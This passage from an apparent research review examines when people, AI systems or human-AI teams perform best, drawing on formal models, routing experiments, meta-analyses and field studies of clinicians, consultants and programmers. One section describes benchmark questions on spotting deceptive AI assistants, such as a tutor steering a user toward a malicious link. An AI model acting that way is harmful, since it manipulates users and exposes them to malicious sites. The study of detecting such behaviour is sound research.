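The totals put the clinic in the automation regime. But suppose the program decides the sharp photographs, a dermatologist with the program's advice decides the slightly blurred ones, and a dermatologist without that advice decides the badly blurred ones. The total is then 97 + 47 + 27 = 171, which is 10 more than the program gets alone, although nobody's judgment has improved. The main difficulty in practice is sorting the photographs before anyone knows the right answers.

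### Automation, advice or a person alone

Fügener, Walzner and Gupta (2025), in *Roles of Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Humans*, distinguish between-task from within-task complementarity, where a task is a single case such as one photograph. Between-task complementarity means that people and the AI do well on different tasks, which favours automating some tasks and leaving others to people. Within-task complementarity means that people accept good advice on a task more readily than bad advice, which favours giving them advice.

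Let p_H and p_AI be the chances that the person and the AI are right on a task. Let r be the chance that good advice corrects a person who would have been wrong, and s the chance that bad advice misleads a person who would have been right. The chance that the advised person is right is then

p_AI[p_H + r(1 − p_H)] + (1 − p_AI)(1 − s)p_H

If R is the AI's odds of being right divided by the person's odds, the best choice follows from two conditions:

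- The advised person beats the unaided person if R > s/r.
- The AI alone beats the advised person if R > (1 − s)/(1 − r).

Suppose good advice corrects 60 per cent of a person's mistakes (r = 0.6) and bad advice spoils 20 per cent of their right answers (s = 0.2). Advice is then the best option when R, the AI's odds of being right divided by the person's, is between 1/3 and 2. For a person who is right 75 per cent of the time, this means an AI that is right between 50 and 86 per cent of the time. If the AI is more accurate than that, it should decide alone, and if it is less accurate, the person should decide without it. If r and s are equal, both limits are 1 and advice is never the best option, because the person can't tell good advice from bad and their accuracy with advice is just a weighted average of their own and the AI's.

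The formula assumes that the person's and the AI's errors on a task are independent. If they aren't, R should be the number of cases that only the AI gets right divided by the number that only the person gets right. This version fits two of the clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues reanalysed. In the small-bowel study, R was 1.33, above the automation limit of 1.29, and the AI narrowly beat the team. In the colitis study, R was 0.82, below the limit of 1.18, and the team beat the AI.

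Automating a task also frees someone's time. Fügener and colleagues model this by adding a fixed benefit to the AI's accuracy. On the slightly blurred photographs, the team is right 78 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent. If the time saved on every 100 photographs produces ten more right answers elsewhere, automation yields 83 right answers in total and becomes the better choice. For the badly blurred photographs, a dermatologist is still the better choice, with 67.5 right answers per 100 compared with 60 for automation, including those gained from the time saved.

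In one scenario, people are at most 10 percentage points more accurate than the AI on any task. With the same benefit of a tenth, no task should go to an unaided person. Advice is worthwhile only if good advice changes people's answers more than twice as often as bad advice does.

### A simulated split of 100 images

To see how much splitting the work could help, the researchers used data from an experiment they had run in 2019, in which 458 online workers sorted the same 100 images into ten categories, such as breeds of dog. 146 workers had no help, 160 saw an image classifier's answer, and 152 saw both its answer and its certainty. The classifier was right on 77 images.

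The simulated organization had enough staff for one person per image and used the classifier's certainty to assign the work. In a line fitted to the data, an unaided person's accuracy rose from 44 per cent where the classifier had almost no certainty to 75 per cent where it was fully certain. If the classifier's certainty matched its accuracy, an unaided person would be more accurate than the classifier wherever its certainty was below about 64 per cent.

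In the best split, the classifier decided the 64 easiest images, one person with advice decided each of the next 16, and people without advice decided the hardest 20. Automating the easiest images freed enough people for about four to work on each hard image. The table gives the gain over one unaided person per image, in percentage points.

| Part of the data | Automate everything | Advise on everything | Split |
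|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8.9 | 11.7 | 19.5 |
| Low between-task complementarity | 9.4 | 8.4 | 9.1 |
| High between-task complementarity | 8.3 | 15.1 | 24.0 |
| Low within-task complementarity | 9.5 | 9.3 | 17.5 |
| High within-task complementarity | 8.3 | 14.3 | 18.6 |
| AI weaker than people | −8.2 | 1.9 | 6.8 |
| AI stronger than people | 25.9 | 21.5 | 25.6 |

Overall, the split got about 88 images right, compared with 77 for the classifier and about 80 for people with advice. Of the 19.5 points gained, 16.9 came from letting the classifier decide some of the images and 3.0 from moving people to the hard ones. Advice on the 16 images in the middle reduced the gain by 0.4. So advice helped a lot when people had to decide every image, but not once the classifier had taken the easy ones. However, advice added 6.1 points to the split in the part of the data where people were good at telling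 right advice from wrong.

Splitting the work did no better than full automation where the same images were hard for both people and the classifier, or where the classifier was more accurate than people. Image classifiers have improved greatly since 2019, so the last row is probably the best guide to what splitting the work would add on these images now.

The workers had seen all 100 images in random order, so the experiment didn't test how people work under the split. People who received only hard images might take more care or give up sooner. Showing workers the classifier's certainty made little difference, because they followed fewer of its wrong answers but also slightly fewer of its right ones.

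### When to show, withhold or act on a prediction

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, designed a way to split cases between people and an AI and tested it on people who worked under it. Their method needs only one curve, V(x), the chance that a person classifies a case correctly after seeing the AI's probability, x, that the answer is "yes". If the AI's probabilities are calibrated, the AI alone is right with a chance of x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The AI should decide the cases where that chance is higher than V(x), and a person should decide the rest.

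Whether to show people the AI's probability depends on the shape of the curve V, which gives a person's chance of being right at each probability. Suppose the AI gives a probability of 50 per cent in half of the cases and 90 per cent in the other half. If people see these figures, their average chance of being right is halfway between V(0.5) and V(0.9). If they know only the average probability, 70 per cent, their chance is V(0.7). When the curve is bowl-shaped, the halfway value is at least as high as V(0.7), so showing the figures is never worse. Withholding them can be better if confident predictions make people stop checking for themselves.

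The experiment used statements based on Wikipedia, about 65 per cent of them true. The AI was GPT-4o without web access, while the participants could search the web. In July 2024, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and could see the AI's probability that each statement was true. Plotted against that probability, their accuracy formed a roughly bowl-shaped curve. When the AI gave a probability of 50 per cent, people were right 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the AI. But they did worse than the AI whenever its probability was below 33 per cent or above 69 per cent.

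In September 2024, 2,000 other people worked under policies based on that curve. GPT-4o alone would have scored 73.3 per cent.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People decide everything with the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without it | 74.8% | 74.7% |
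| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest with its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |

People who always saw the AI's probability did slightly worse than the AI alone, which is the automation regime. The best split beat the AI by 1.6 percentage points, which was statistically significant. Showing people the probability on the uncertain statements added only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance. As in the image simulation, most of the benefit came from dividing the cases between people and the AI rather than having them work on the same cases together.

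Agarwal and colleagues trained a statistical model to combine the AI's probabilities with people's own assessments, and it scored 75.3 per cent, so there was little more to gain. The split also cut the average time people spent per statement from about 45 seconds to 20, which matters if an organization can use that time elsewhere.

The fact-checkers and the radiologists in the earlier experiment both gave the AI too little weight relative to their own evidence, but for different reasons. The radiologists heavily discounted the AI. The fact-checkers gave it a weight of 0.8, close to the correct value of 1, but gave their own evidence a weight of 1.6. Correcting this overconfidence would have raised their accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the slight underweighting of the AI would have raised it by 0.1.

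### What fails when the evidence is dependent

The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. This assumption can fail when the human's evidence and the AI's are dependent, either because the evidence overlaps or because the same cases are hard for both the human and the AI.

Agarwal and colleagues illustrate this with a person and an AI whose evidence is perfectly correlated. If the AI's probability is 50 per cent, the person is equally unsure and is right half the time. Suppose instead that the AI is certain in every case, with "yes" and "no" equally common, and the designer withholds its answers. The person again sees an average probability of 50 per cent but, because their evidence matches the AI's, is certain in every case and always right. Accuracy at 50 per cent probability is therefore 50 per cent in the first situation and 100 per cent in the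 second, so a single curve can't describe both.

In the fact-checking experiment, unaided people's assessments correlated only weakly with the AI's, at 0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones. The clearest prediction error was for people working without the AI, who scored 1.6 points higher than predicted. This is probably because statements on which the AI was confident were also somewhat easier for people. The error could be larger when a radiologist and a program read the same X-ray.

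Dependence between people and the AI is less of a problem for the choice between showing a prediction and acting on it directly. Researchers measure the curve while people can see the AI's probabilities, so it already reflects whatever those people and that AI have in common. The independence assumption matters more for predicting what happens when a designer withholds the probabilities or replaces the AI.

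Agarwal and colleagues make a prediction of the second kind for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2026. They combine its probabilities on 5,000 statements with the curve they had measured for people using GPT-4o.

| AI | AI alone | People with its probability | Best split | Share left to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

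With the newer model, people would still decide roughly one in seven statements, but this would add less than half a point. Most of those statements lie near the edge of the range where people do better than the model, so it hardly matters who decides them.

Even this small gain is doubtful. People who search the web may also struggle with the statements that leave Sol unsure after a web search, in which case the old curve overestimates their accuracy. Wrong or ambiguous labels also accounted for 12 of the 20 apparent Sol errors that the researchers checked. If that proportion is typical, Sol's true error rate is closer to 5 per cent than to 14, and people have fewer real mistakes to correct.

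### Using confidence to find the AI's mistakes

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* tested splitting the work case by case on a wider range of tasks than fact-checking alone. Its 1,886 questions came from nine sources and covered specialist knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and the detection of deceptive AI assistants. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, and 420 online workers supplied the unaided human answers.

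The researchers first dropped one source of questions, which the AI almost always answered correctly. They used 40 per cent of the remaining questions to set confidence thresholds for sending a question to people, and tested the thresholds on the other 952. The workers' majority answers were right 49.9 per cent of the time and the AI's answers 68.9 per cent. The best routing rule scored 69.3 per cent, which is about four more correct answers than the AI gave alone. The researchers estimated that a study of this size had only a 5.4 per cent chance of detecting a real effect that small, barely more than the 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when there is no effect.

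The AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9 per cent of the questions. Perfect routing, the imaginary selector Ferrario uses as a benchmark, would therefore have scored about 78 per cent. The rules achieved less than a twentieth of that possible gain because the AI was often as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. On the deception questions, its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

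The kind of question may be a better guide than confidence to whether a person or the AI should answer it. In one set of deception questions, those that only people got right involved social manipulation, such as an assistant steering the conversation towards a researcher's email address, while those that only the AI got right involved technical threats, such as disguised links. But the researchers noticed this pattern by reading the results, and they have not yet tested a rule that uses it to assign questions.

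They also tried helping people with the questions the AI was least confident about. Workers saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On 122 test questions, this raised individual workers' accuracy from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent. The AI's own accuracy was 37.7 per cent.

The gain over unaided workers is substantial, but the lead over the AI is too small to show complementarity. On 122 questions, a lead of 0.6 points amounts to less than one question. By majority vote, the assisted workers got 47 right and the AI got 46. The published totals imply that only the workers were right on 17 questions and only the AI on 16. Routing questions between assisted workers and the AI had a significant advantage in a statistical model of individual answers, but not in the same analysis of majority answers.

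| | Workers alone | Workers with two suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| AI wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% |

Most of the improvement came from workers adopting correct suggestions. Their 5.3-point gain on questions where the AI was wrong was not statistically significant. The researchers see overreliance, because workers adopted a suggestion 61 per cent of the time even when the AI was wrong. But workers did no worse on those questions than people who had seen no suggestions, so many of them would probably have been wrong anyway. The suggestions failed to help people catch the AI's mistakes, which is a less serious problem than causing new ones.

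Another method split the work within each question. The AI divided a question into about nine smaller ones, answered those it was confident about, left the rest to a worker and assembled a final answer. This helped with questions that required a chain of separate facts, but it produced a wrong answer to every deception question in the test. In one case, an AI tutor was trying to get a user to click on a malicious link during a chat about gardening. The method produced ten smaller questions about gardening and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

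### Training an AI on what people miss

Splitting cases between people and an AI works better when they have different strengths, and developers can try to create that difference by training the AI on what people miss. But Amin and colleagues argue in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* that people may lose trust in an AI that contradicts their confident judgments.

They prove that a single AI can't be best at both agreeing with people and correcting them. As agreement approaches its maximum, the error correction lost for each further unit of agreement grows without limit. This rate can become enormous without a large total loss of error correction, because a small change to the AI near the maximum hardly affects agreement but may steadily improve error correction. The result is a good reason not to push for maximum agreement, but it doesn't rule out a good compromise.

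To compare designs, Amin and colleagues used pictures of five everyday objects, which people recognize easily, and five dog breeds, which they confuse. A pilot study supplied 4,644 human labels for 500 pictures. The researchers used these labels to simulate people's answers to 4,054 test pictures, their confidence, and their decisions to follow or ignore each AI. Without an AI, the simulated people scored 65.1 per cent.

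| AI | AI alone | Team | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.9% | 69.1% | Augmentation, automation regime |
| Trained to agree with people | 61.7% | 60.7% | Impairment, human-best region |
| Trained to correct people | 61.0% | 70.0% | Augmentation, complementarity |
| Trained for the team's accuracy | 65.0% | 70.9% | Augmentation, complementarity |
| Switches between agreeing and correcting | 82.6% | 75.1% | Augmentation, automation regime |

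The results for the AI trained to correct people partly support the advice. Alone, it was almost 9 points less accurate than the standard AI, yet people working with it did slightly better than people working with the standard one. They lost some trust in it, which reduced its benefit but did not cancel it. The AI trained to agree did harm, because people trusted it and followed it on the dog breeds, where it was weak.

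Switching produced the most accurate team. It used whichever of the two specialized AIs was more confident, so it didn't require a measure of the person's confidence. But the switching AI was 7.5 points more accurate alone than with its simulated users, so letting it decide everything would have been the most accurate option. The comparison with the standard AI is also biased toward switching, because the researchers stopped training early, at about human accuracy, to leave people something to contribute. A fully trained standard AI might have matched the switching AI without two specialists.

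The tension between correcting people and keeping their trust arises only if a person has the final say. An organization that can let an AI decide some cases alone could give the error-correcting AI the cases where people are usually unsure, and it would then no longer matter whether people followed its advice. If a person must make every decision, developers still need to measure how quickly real users lose trust in an AI that contradicts them.

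## Meta-analyses: how often each outcome occurs

One experiment can show whether people alone, the AI alone or the two together did best on one task with one AI. To estimate how often each outcome occurs, researchers pool many experiments in a meta-analysis. Two large meta-analyses, from 2024 and 2026, found that people on average do better with an AI than without it, but that human-AI teams on average do worse than the better of the person or the AI alone.

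### A common scale

Experiments measure performance in different units, such as accuracy, minutes or marks out of seven, so meta-analysts must first convert the results to one scale. They usually use Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. If unaided dermatologists average 74 per cent, those with a program average 78, and individual scores in each group have a standard deviation of 8 points, g is 4/8, or 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

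The same 4 points would give a g of 1 if the dermatologists' accuracy varied half as much, so converting g back into accuracy requires knowing the spread.

The first comparison is between the team and the human alone. A positive g means augmentation, and a negative g means impairment. The second comparison is between the team and either the human alone or the AI alone, whichever had the better average. Here a positive g means complementarity. A negative g means automation if the AI had the better average, and puts the result in the human-best region if the human did.

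### Experiments from 2020 to 2023

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the journal version of their review, pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, most of which used non-generative AI. Every experiment measured the performance of the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, people with an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), so the average person with an AI did better than about 74 per cent of unaided people. But the combination did worse on average than whichever of the human or the AI was better alone (g = −0.23, −0.39 to −0.07).

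The teams' average g against the AI alone was 0.30, with an interval that just includes zero, so the second figure does not mean that the AI alone usually beat the team. Two invented experiments show how teams can score higher on average than both the human alone and the AI alone, yet lower than the average of whichever was better in each experiment. In the first, the human scores 80, the AI 60 and the team 82. In the second, the human scores 60, the AI 80 and the team 74. The team averages 78, against 70 for the human and 70 for the AI, but the better of the two averages 80. An employer could get that 80 only by knowing in advance whether the human or the AI was better at each task.

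The result depended heavily on whether the human or the AI was stronger. Compared with the better of the two alone, the human-AI combination had an effect size (g) of 0.46 when the human was stronger and −0.54 when the AI was. The overall average therefore depends on how often each was stronger. The AI was stronger in two thirds of the comparisons. If the human had been stronger in 54 per cent of them, the same two effect sizes would have given an average of about zero.

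Vaccaro and colleagues also estimated how much the true effects vary, using separate models for the two groups. If the effects are normally distributed, these estimates can be used to calculate roughly how often each outcome occurred.

| | Human stronger (121 effect sizes) | AI stronger (249 effect sizes) |
|---|---|---|
| g, team against human alone | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| Share with augmentation | 71% | 90% |
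| g, team against better party | 0.39 | −0.53 |
| Share with complementarity | 71% | 32% |

(Where the human is stronger, the human is also the better party, so the two comparisons are the same.)

By this estimate, the team did best in about 45 per cent of comparisons, the AI alone in 46 per cent and the human alone in 9 per cent. Impairment occurred in about 16 per cent, and was three times as common where the AI was the weaker party. The results are similar in a direct count of the decision tasks scored by accuracy, where the team beat both the human and the AI in 140 of 315 comparisons, or 44 per cent. In another 25 it beat only the AI, and in the remaining 150 it did not beat the AI. Complementarity was common in these experiments, even though the average team fell short of it.

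Results also differed by type of task. On decisions, people working with AI did worse than the better party (g = −0.27). On creation tasks, such as writing a text, they did better (g = 0.19), but this gain was not significant (interval −0.09 to 0.48) and was based on only 34 effect sizes. The difference between the two kinds of task was significant. When people had to estimate a number, they gained the most from the AI (0.91 over the human alone) and also fell furthest short of the better party (−0.81), as would be expected if the AI was much better than people at those estimates.

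### Why it matters which party is stronger

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. They cite an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong in which the AI alone scored 73 per cent both at identifying birds and at spotting fake hotel reviews. With the AI's help, people's scores rose from 81 to 90 per cent on the birds and from 55 to 69 per cent on the reviews, so they beat the AI only on the birds.

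These numbers fit the suggestion. If people's errors were independent of the AI's, correct advice must have fixed at least 65 per cent of the mistakes it could have fixed on birds, even if wrong advice never misled anyone. If correct advice worked equally well on the hotel reviews, the score of 69 per cent would mean that wrong advice led people to abandon about half of the right answers it contradicted.

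But the general pattern could arise without any difference in judgment. The radiologists and online workers in earlier experiments gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight it deserved according to the models, so their decisions stayed close to the ones they would have made alone. Someone who underweights the AI this much will score close to the human working alone, and so well below the AI when the AI is stronger.

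Either explanation is compatible with an automation threshold, above which the AI alone beats the team. The rest of the theory remains untested, because neither meta-analysis records how much evidence the human and the AI shared. Amin and colleagues predict that two equally good AIs will have different effects if one's evidence overlaps more with the user's, and a meta-analyst with only average scores can't tell those AIs apart. Researchers who had each person's and each AI's answer to every question could at least estimate how often the two err on the same questions.

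### Experiments with generative AI

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues repeated the meta-analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the data. The agents start from a set of known papers, follow citations in both directions from every paper they accept, and run again on a schedule. By 26 October 2026 they had found 15,495 records, kept 2,403 after reading the abstracts and accepted 420 papers after reading the full text.

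These papers supplied 1,955 effect sizes from 451 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53, 0.45 to 0.61) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35, −0.52 to −0.18). The second average uses only 171 effect sizes from 54 experiments, because the new analysis includes studies that did not test the AI alone. The two averages therefore cover different sets of experiments, and the 54 may be unusual, for instance if researchers are more likely to test the AI alone when they expect it to do well.

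Almost none of the newer review's studies were in the earlier one, so the agreement between the two reviews is good evidence that the pattern is not limited to older AI. In the earlier review, the average g against the better party improved from −0.56 for experiments published in 2020 to 0.11 for those published in 2023. This improvement did not continue with generative AI, although the tasks and selection rules also changed.

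The direction of the second result is more certain than its size. Eight of the 54 experiments were outliers, and excluding them moves g from −0.35 to −0.20, which is still significantly below zero. Excluding outliers from the first comparison removes 49 experiments and lowers g from 0.53 to 0.45.

The gain over unaided people may be an overestimate. Smaller experiments reported larger gains, a pattern Vaccaro and colleagues also found in 2024. This can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. A standard method for filling in missing studies added none to the new data, so the new meta-analysis left its estimate unchanged, but it does not treat this check as conclusive. It found no significant pattern of this kind in the comparison with the better party.

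Real differences between experiments, rather than chance, account for about 93 per cent of the variation in the first comparison and 94 per cent in the second. A hospital that used −0.35 to forecast its own doctors' results would be ignoring most of what determines them. The analysis also pools measures of speed, accuracy and creative quality, although a gain in one is not equivalent to a gain in another.

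The checks on the AI agents' work were small. Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed 30 papers at each stage themselves, and a second agent, built on a different company's model, reviewed another 30. The second agent agreed with 90 per cent of the decisions on abstracts and 83 per cent of those on full papers. The disagreements on full papers arose because it could not get the text. It found no wrong mean, standard deviation or sample size in 30 papers, but that result is compatible with errors in up to about one paper in ten. Two models can also misread a paper in the same way.

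### Division of labour, explanations and feedback

In the new analysis, teams beat unaided people by a wide margin where the AI was stronger than the human, but not where the human was stronger. Having the human and the AI handle different parts of a task was associated with larger gains over the human alone (p = 0.005) and better results relative to the better of the two working alone (p = 0.031). Explanations from the AI were also associated with larger gains over the human alone (p = 0.002). Vaccaro and colleagues tested each feature separately and did not adjust for the number of tests, so they treat these results as ideas for experiments. With so many tests, a p-value of 0.031 could easily arise by chance.

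The earlier review had only three experiments with a planned division of labour, and they show how much depends on the plan:

- Physical therapists corrected an AI's analysis of a patient, and the AI then made the assessment. Accuracy was 93 per cent, against 75 for the therapists and 87 for the AI.
- An AI classified the images it expected to judge better than a person would, and passed on the rest. Accuracy was 84 per cent, against 67 for people and 75 for the AI.
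- People edited summaries that an AI had drafted. The results scored 5.5 out of 7, better than the AI's drafts (4.7) but worse than summaries people wrote alone (5.8).

The two analyses seem to disagree about explanations, since the 2024 review found that explanations made no significant difference. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) offer a possible reason in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They re-examined the 74 papers in that review and recorded whether participants were told the right answer after each case. Only 10 papers included such feedback. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice.

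When people had explanations but no feedback, g against the better party was −0.31 (95 per cent credible interval −0.48 to −0.11). With both, it was 0.30, but the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help mainly when people can find out how reliable the AI is. People can notice something about a case from an explanation, then learn from feedback whether it tends to accompany right or wrong answers.

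The evidence for this is thin, because the combination of feedback and explanations accounts for only 24 effect sizes and none of the experiments assigned feedback at random. If the finding is right, the averages understate what people could achieve with an AI whose mistakes they had time to learn. Doctors would not automatically get that benefit at work, because many find out late, or never, whether a diagnosis was right.

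### Errors in the standard of comparison

Comparing a team with the higher of two measured scores, one for unaided people and one for the AI, makes the team look worse than it is. Suppose unaided people and an AI both have a true accuracy of 75 per cent, and each measurement has a standard error of 2 points. At least one of the two will usually score above 75 by chance, and the higher score will average 76.1. A team that also has a true accuracy of 75 will seem to fall 1.1 points short on average. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, chance has produced a g of −0.11.

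Vaccaro and colleagues describe no correction for this in either analysis. The bias is probably small, because it almost disappears when one party is clearly better. If the AI's true accuracy in the example were 81 per cent, it would nearly always have the higher score, and that score would be right on average. In the 2024 data, where the AI was stronger, the teams were about 0.7 standard deviations above the human and 0.5 below the AI, so the typical gap between the parties was more than one standard deviation. Even if the parties had been tied in every experiment, a bias of 0.11 would explain only a third of the −0.35. Future studies could avoid the problem by using half the data to decide which party is better and the other half to score it.

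A more serious weakness is that the pooled estimates allow for chance in who took part but not in which questions they answered. Some experiments in the 2024 review used 500 images and others as few as 15. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), Riedl and Weidmann reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which 1,621 people judged book reviews, judged beer reviews or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. On the logic questions, the team scored 69.3 per cent, the AI 65.0 and unaided people 58.2, which is complementarity. But there were only 20 questions, and when Riedl and Weidmann treated them as a sample from a larger pool, they could no longer conclude that the team would beat its better member on other questions of the same kind. The result held for the two sets of reviews, which had 50 items each.

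In the same data, teams did better on average than unaided people on items the AI got right, but worse on all 23 items it got wrong. A few more AI errors in the sample could therefore have changed the result from augmentation to impairment, even if people had used the AI the same way.

The AI's score when working alone can also depend on how researchers question it. Riedl and Weidmann, who also analysed the ChatBench records, put GPT-4o's accuracy alone at 71 per cent and Llama-3.1-8b's at 39 per cent, using "few-shot" prompts, which show a model some solved examples before the question. Kong and colleagues, working with the same records, put the two models at 88.4 and 78.7 per cent. People who used GPT-4o did better than the model alone if its score is taken as 71 per cent, but worse if it is taken as 88.4. Part of the difference between the teams' scores may come from which questions each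 included, but it is too large to come only from that. A meta-analysis that copies "AI alone" scores from published papers therefore depends on choices like this one, which can matter more than the bias from picking the better party.

### Clinical medicine

A single field may have too few experiments to support an average. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, searched four databases up to June 2025 for studies that compared clinicians with and without a language model, and found ten that met their criteria. Only two measured the accuracy of diagnosis or interpretation in a way that could be pooled. Clinicians with a model were right 1.59 times as often as those without, but the confidence interval runs from 0.08 to 32.74, which is too wide to show whether the model helped or hurt.

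Two studies that combined diagnosis and treatment into one score showed a gain of 4.9 percentage points (0.65 to 9.12). But for a new study in a different setting, Wang and colleagues predict a result between a loss of 32 points and a gain of 41. Three studies of speed showed no overall difference. Models improved the quality of clinical documents, but about 26 to 36 per cent of the output contained factual errors. In the studies that also scored the AI alone, the person and AI together did not always score higher than the AI.

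*Human-AI teaming in healthcare* is a larger analysis, pooling 52 clinical studies of medical AI of all kinds. It found that AI could improve clinicians' performance, but the teams rarely achieved full complementarity. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones. This fits the theory that the same AI adds less to the judgment of someone who already knows more, although juniors may also be more willing to take advice. Clinicians gained more when they saw the case and the AI's output together than when they judged the case before seeing the output, but the two groups of studies also differed in their tasks and AIs.

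Individual trials are often too small to show whether a person working with an AI performs differently from the AI alone. In *From Tool to Teammate*, the AI alone scored 90 per cent, and the two groups of clinicians who used it averaged 82 and 85 per cent. With 70 clinicians in the trial, neither group's score differed from the AI's by a statistically significant amount.

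## Field studies and deployed systems

Most field studies compare workers who have an AI with workers who don't, because few employers would let an untested program deal with customers or patients alone just to measure its performance. These studies can show augmentation or impairment, but seldom whether the AI alone would have done better than either group. Their strength is that people do realistic work, often for months, and that the results include downsides such as time spent.

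### Customer support agents

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 customer support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions from small American businesses in online chats. From autumn 2020 the company gave some of them a tool built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. The tool suggested replies, which the agents could use, edit or ignore.

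The company could train only a few agents at a time, so members of the same team got the tool in different months. This let the researchers compare agents who had just received it with agents who had not. Managers chose who went first, and the agents they chose were already faster than those who never got the tool. After allowing for each agent's earlier performance and experience, the researchers found that agents solved 15 per cent more problems per hour with the tool. A small pilot with randomly chosen users gave similar results.

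Most of the gain was in speed. Agents finished each chat 8.5 per cent sooner and handled more chats at once, while the share of problems they solved rose by only 1.3 percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance.

With the tool, the least skilled fifth of agents solved 36 per cent more problems per hour. The most skilled fifth had no significant gain, and their customers were slightly less satisfied and slightly less likely to get their problem solved. Less experienced agents also gained more. Those with the tool and two months' experience did as well as agents without it who had more than six months' experience.

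These results fit the prediction that an AI adds less to the judgment of people who already know more. The overlap was probably also highest for the best agents, because the developer gave extra weight to top performers' chats when training the tool. Distrust is an unlikely explanation, since skilled agents followed the suggestions about as often as unskilled ones. But the theory is about errors and the main gain was in speed, so these results test it only loosely.

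The gains also varied with how common the problem was. The tool shortened chats on the most common problems by about 10 per cent, on moderately rare ones by 14 per cent and on the rarest by 11 per cent. It helped most with moderately rare problems because agents had already seen the common ones many times and the developer had little data on the rarest.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not measure how well the tool performed without an agent. It could not have replaced the agents, because it made no suggestions in 30 to 40 per cent of chats. Current chatbots can handle whole conversations, so a company deciding now whether to give its agents an AI tool would also need to test a chatbot working alone.

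### Consultants inside and outside GPT-4's reach

Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group on realistic assignments. They randomly assigned each consultant to work with no AI, GPT-4, or GPT-4 plus a short course on prompting. The study was published in a journal in 2026 but used GPT-4 as it stood at the end of April 2023.

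About half of the consultants did 18 small tasks involved in developing a new shoe, such as dividing up the market and drafting a press release. Earlier tests had shown that GPT-4 could do such work well. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2 per cent more of the tasks and worked 25.1 per cent faster than those without AI. On a scale from 1 to 10, the average quality of their answers was 5.7 without the course and 5.9 with it, compared with 4.4 for consultants without AI. Both stronger and weaker consultants improved, the weaker ones by more.

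The others had to solve a business problem using figures and interviews. The researchers had designed the problem so that GPT-4 would need human guidance to get it right.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Score for coherence | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

GPT-4 made these consultants faster and their answers more coherent, but it also made the answers wrong more often. Ranking the three groups by how well their answers read would reverse their order by correctness. The course on prompting did not help, and may have made matters worse by increasing people's trust in GPT-4 without showing them when it was wrong, though the 11-point difference between the two GPT-4 groups could also be due to chance.

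The result for correctness is impairment. The experiment did not test GPT-4 alone, but the researchers chose a problem that GPT-4 handled badly, so the result most likely falls in the human-best region. The shoe tasks show augmentation, which could be either complementarity or automation.

Experienced people working in their own field often could not tell that a problem was beyond GPT-4's abilities. Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the boundary of an AI's abilities a "jagged technological frontier", because two tasks that seem equally hard to a person can lie on opposite sides of it. The problem was chosen so that GPT-4 would fail, and newer models would probably solve it, so people's difficulty in recognizing the AI's limits is the more lasting finding. A single problem chosen this way cannot show how often AI harms consultants' work.

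### Programmers and the choice of measure

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen programmers took part, all working on large open-source projects to which they had contributed for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers decided at random whether to allow AI on each. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

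Tasks took the programmers 19 per cent longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to save 24 per cent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20 per cent. They were free not to use it, so they seem to have kept using it because they misjudged its effect.

This is impairment measured by time. The trial might have shown little difference in accuracy, because other programmers usually reviewed the finished code and the projects had strict standards. In the theory, a person can ignore bad advice without any loss, but reading a bad suggestion takes time even if the programmer rejects it. GPT-4 had the opposite effect on the consultants with the difficult business problem, saving them time but making them less accurate.

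METR began a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025. In a February update, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time per task by 18 per cent for ten programmers from the first trial and by 4 per cent for 47 new recruits. The confidence intervals, from 38 per cent less time to 9 per cent more for the first group and from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more for the second, both include no effect.

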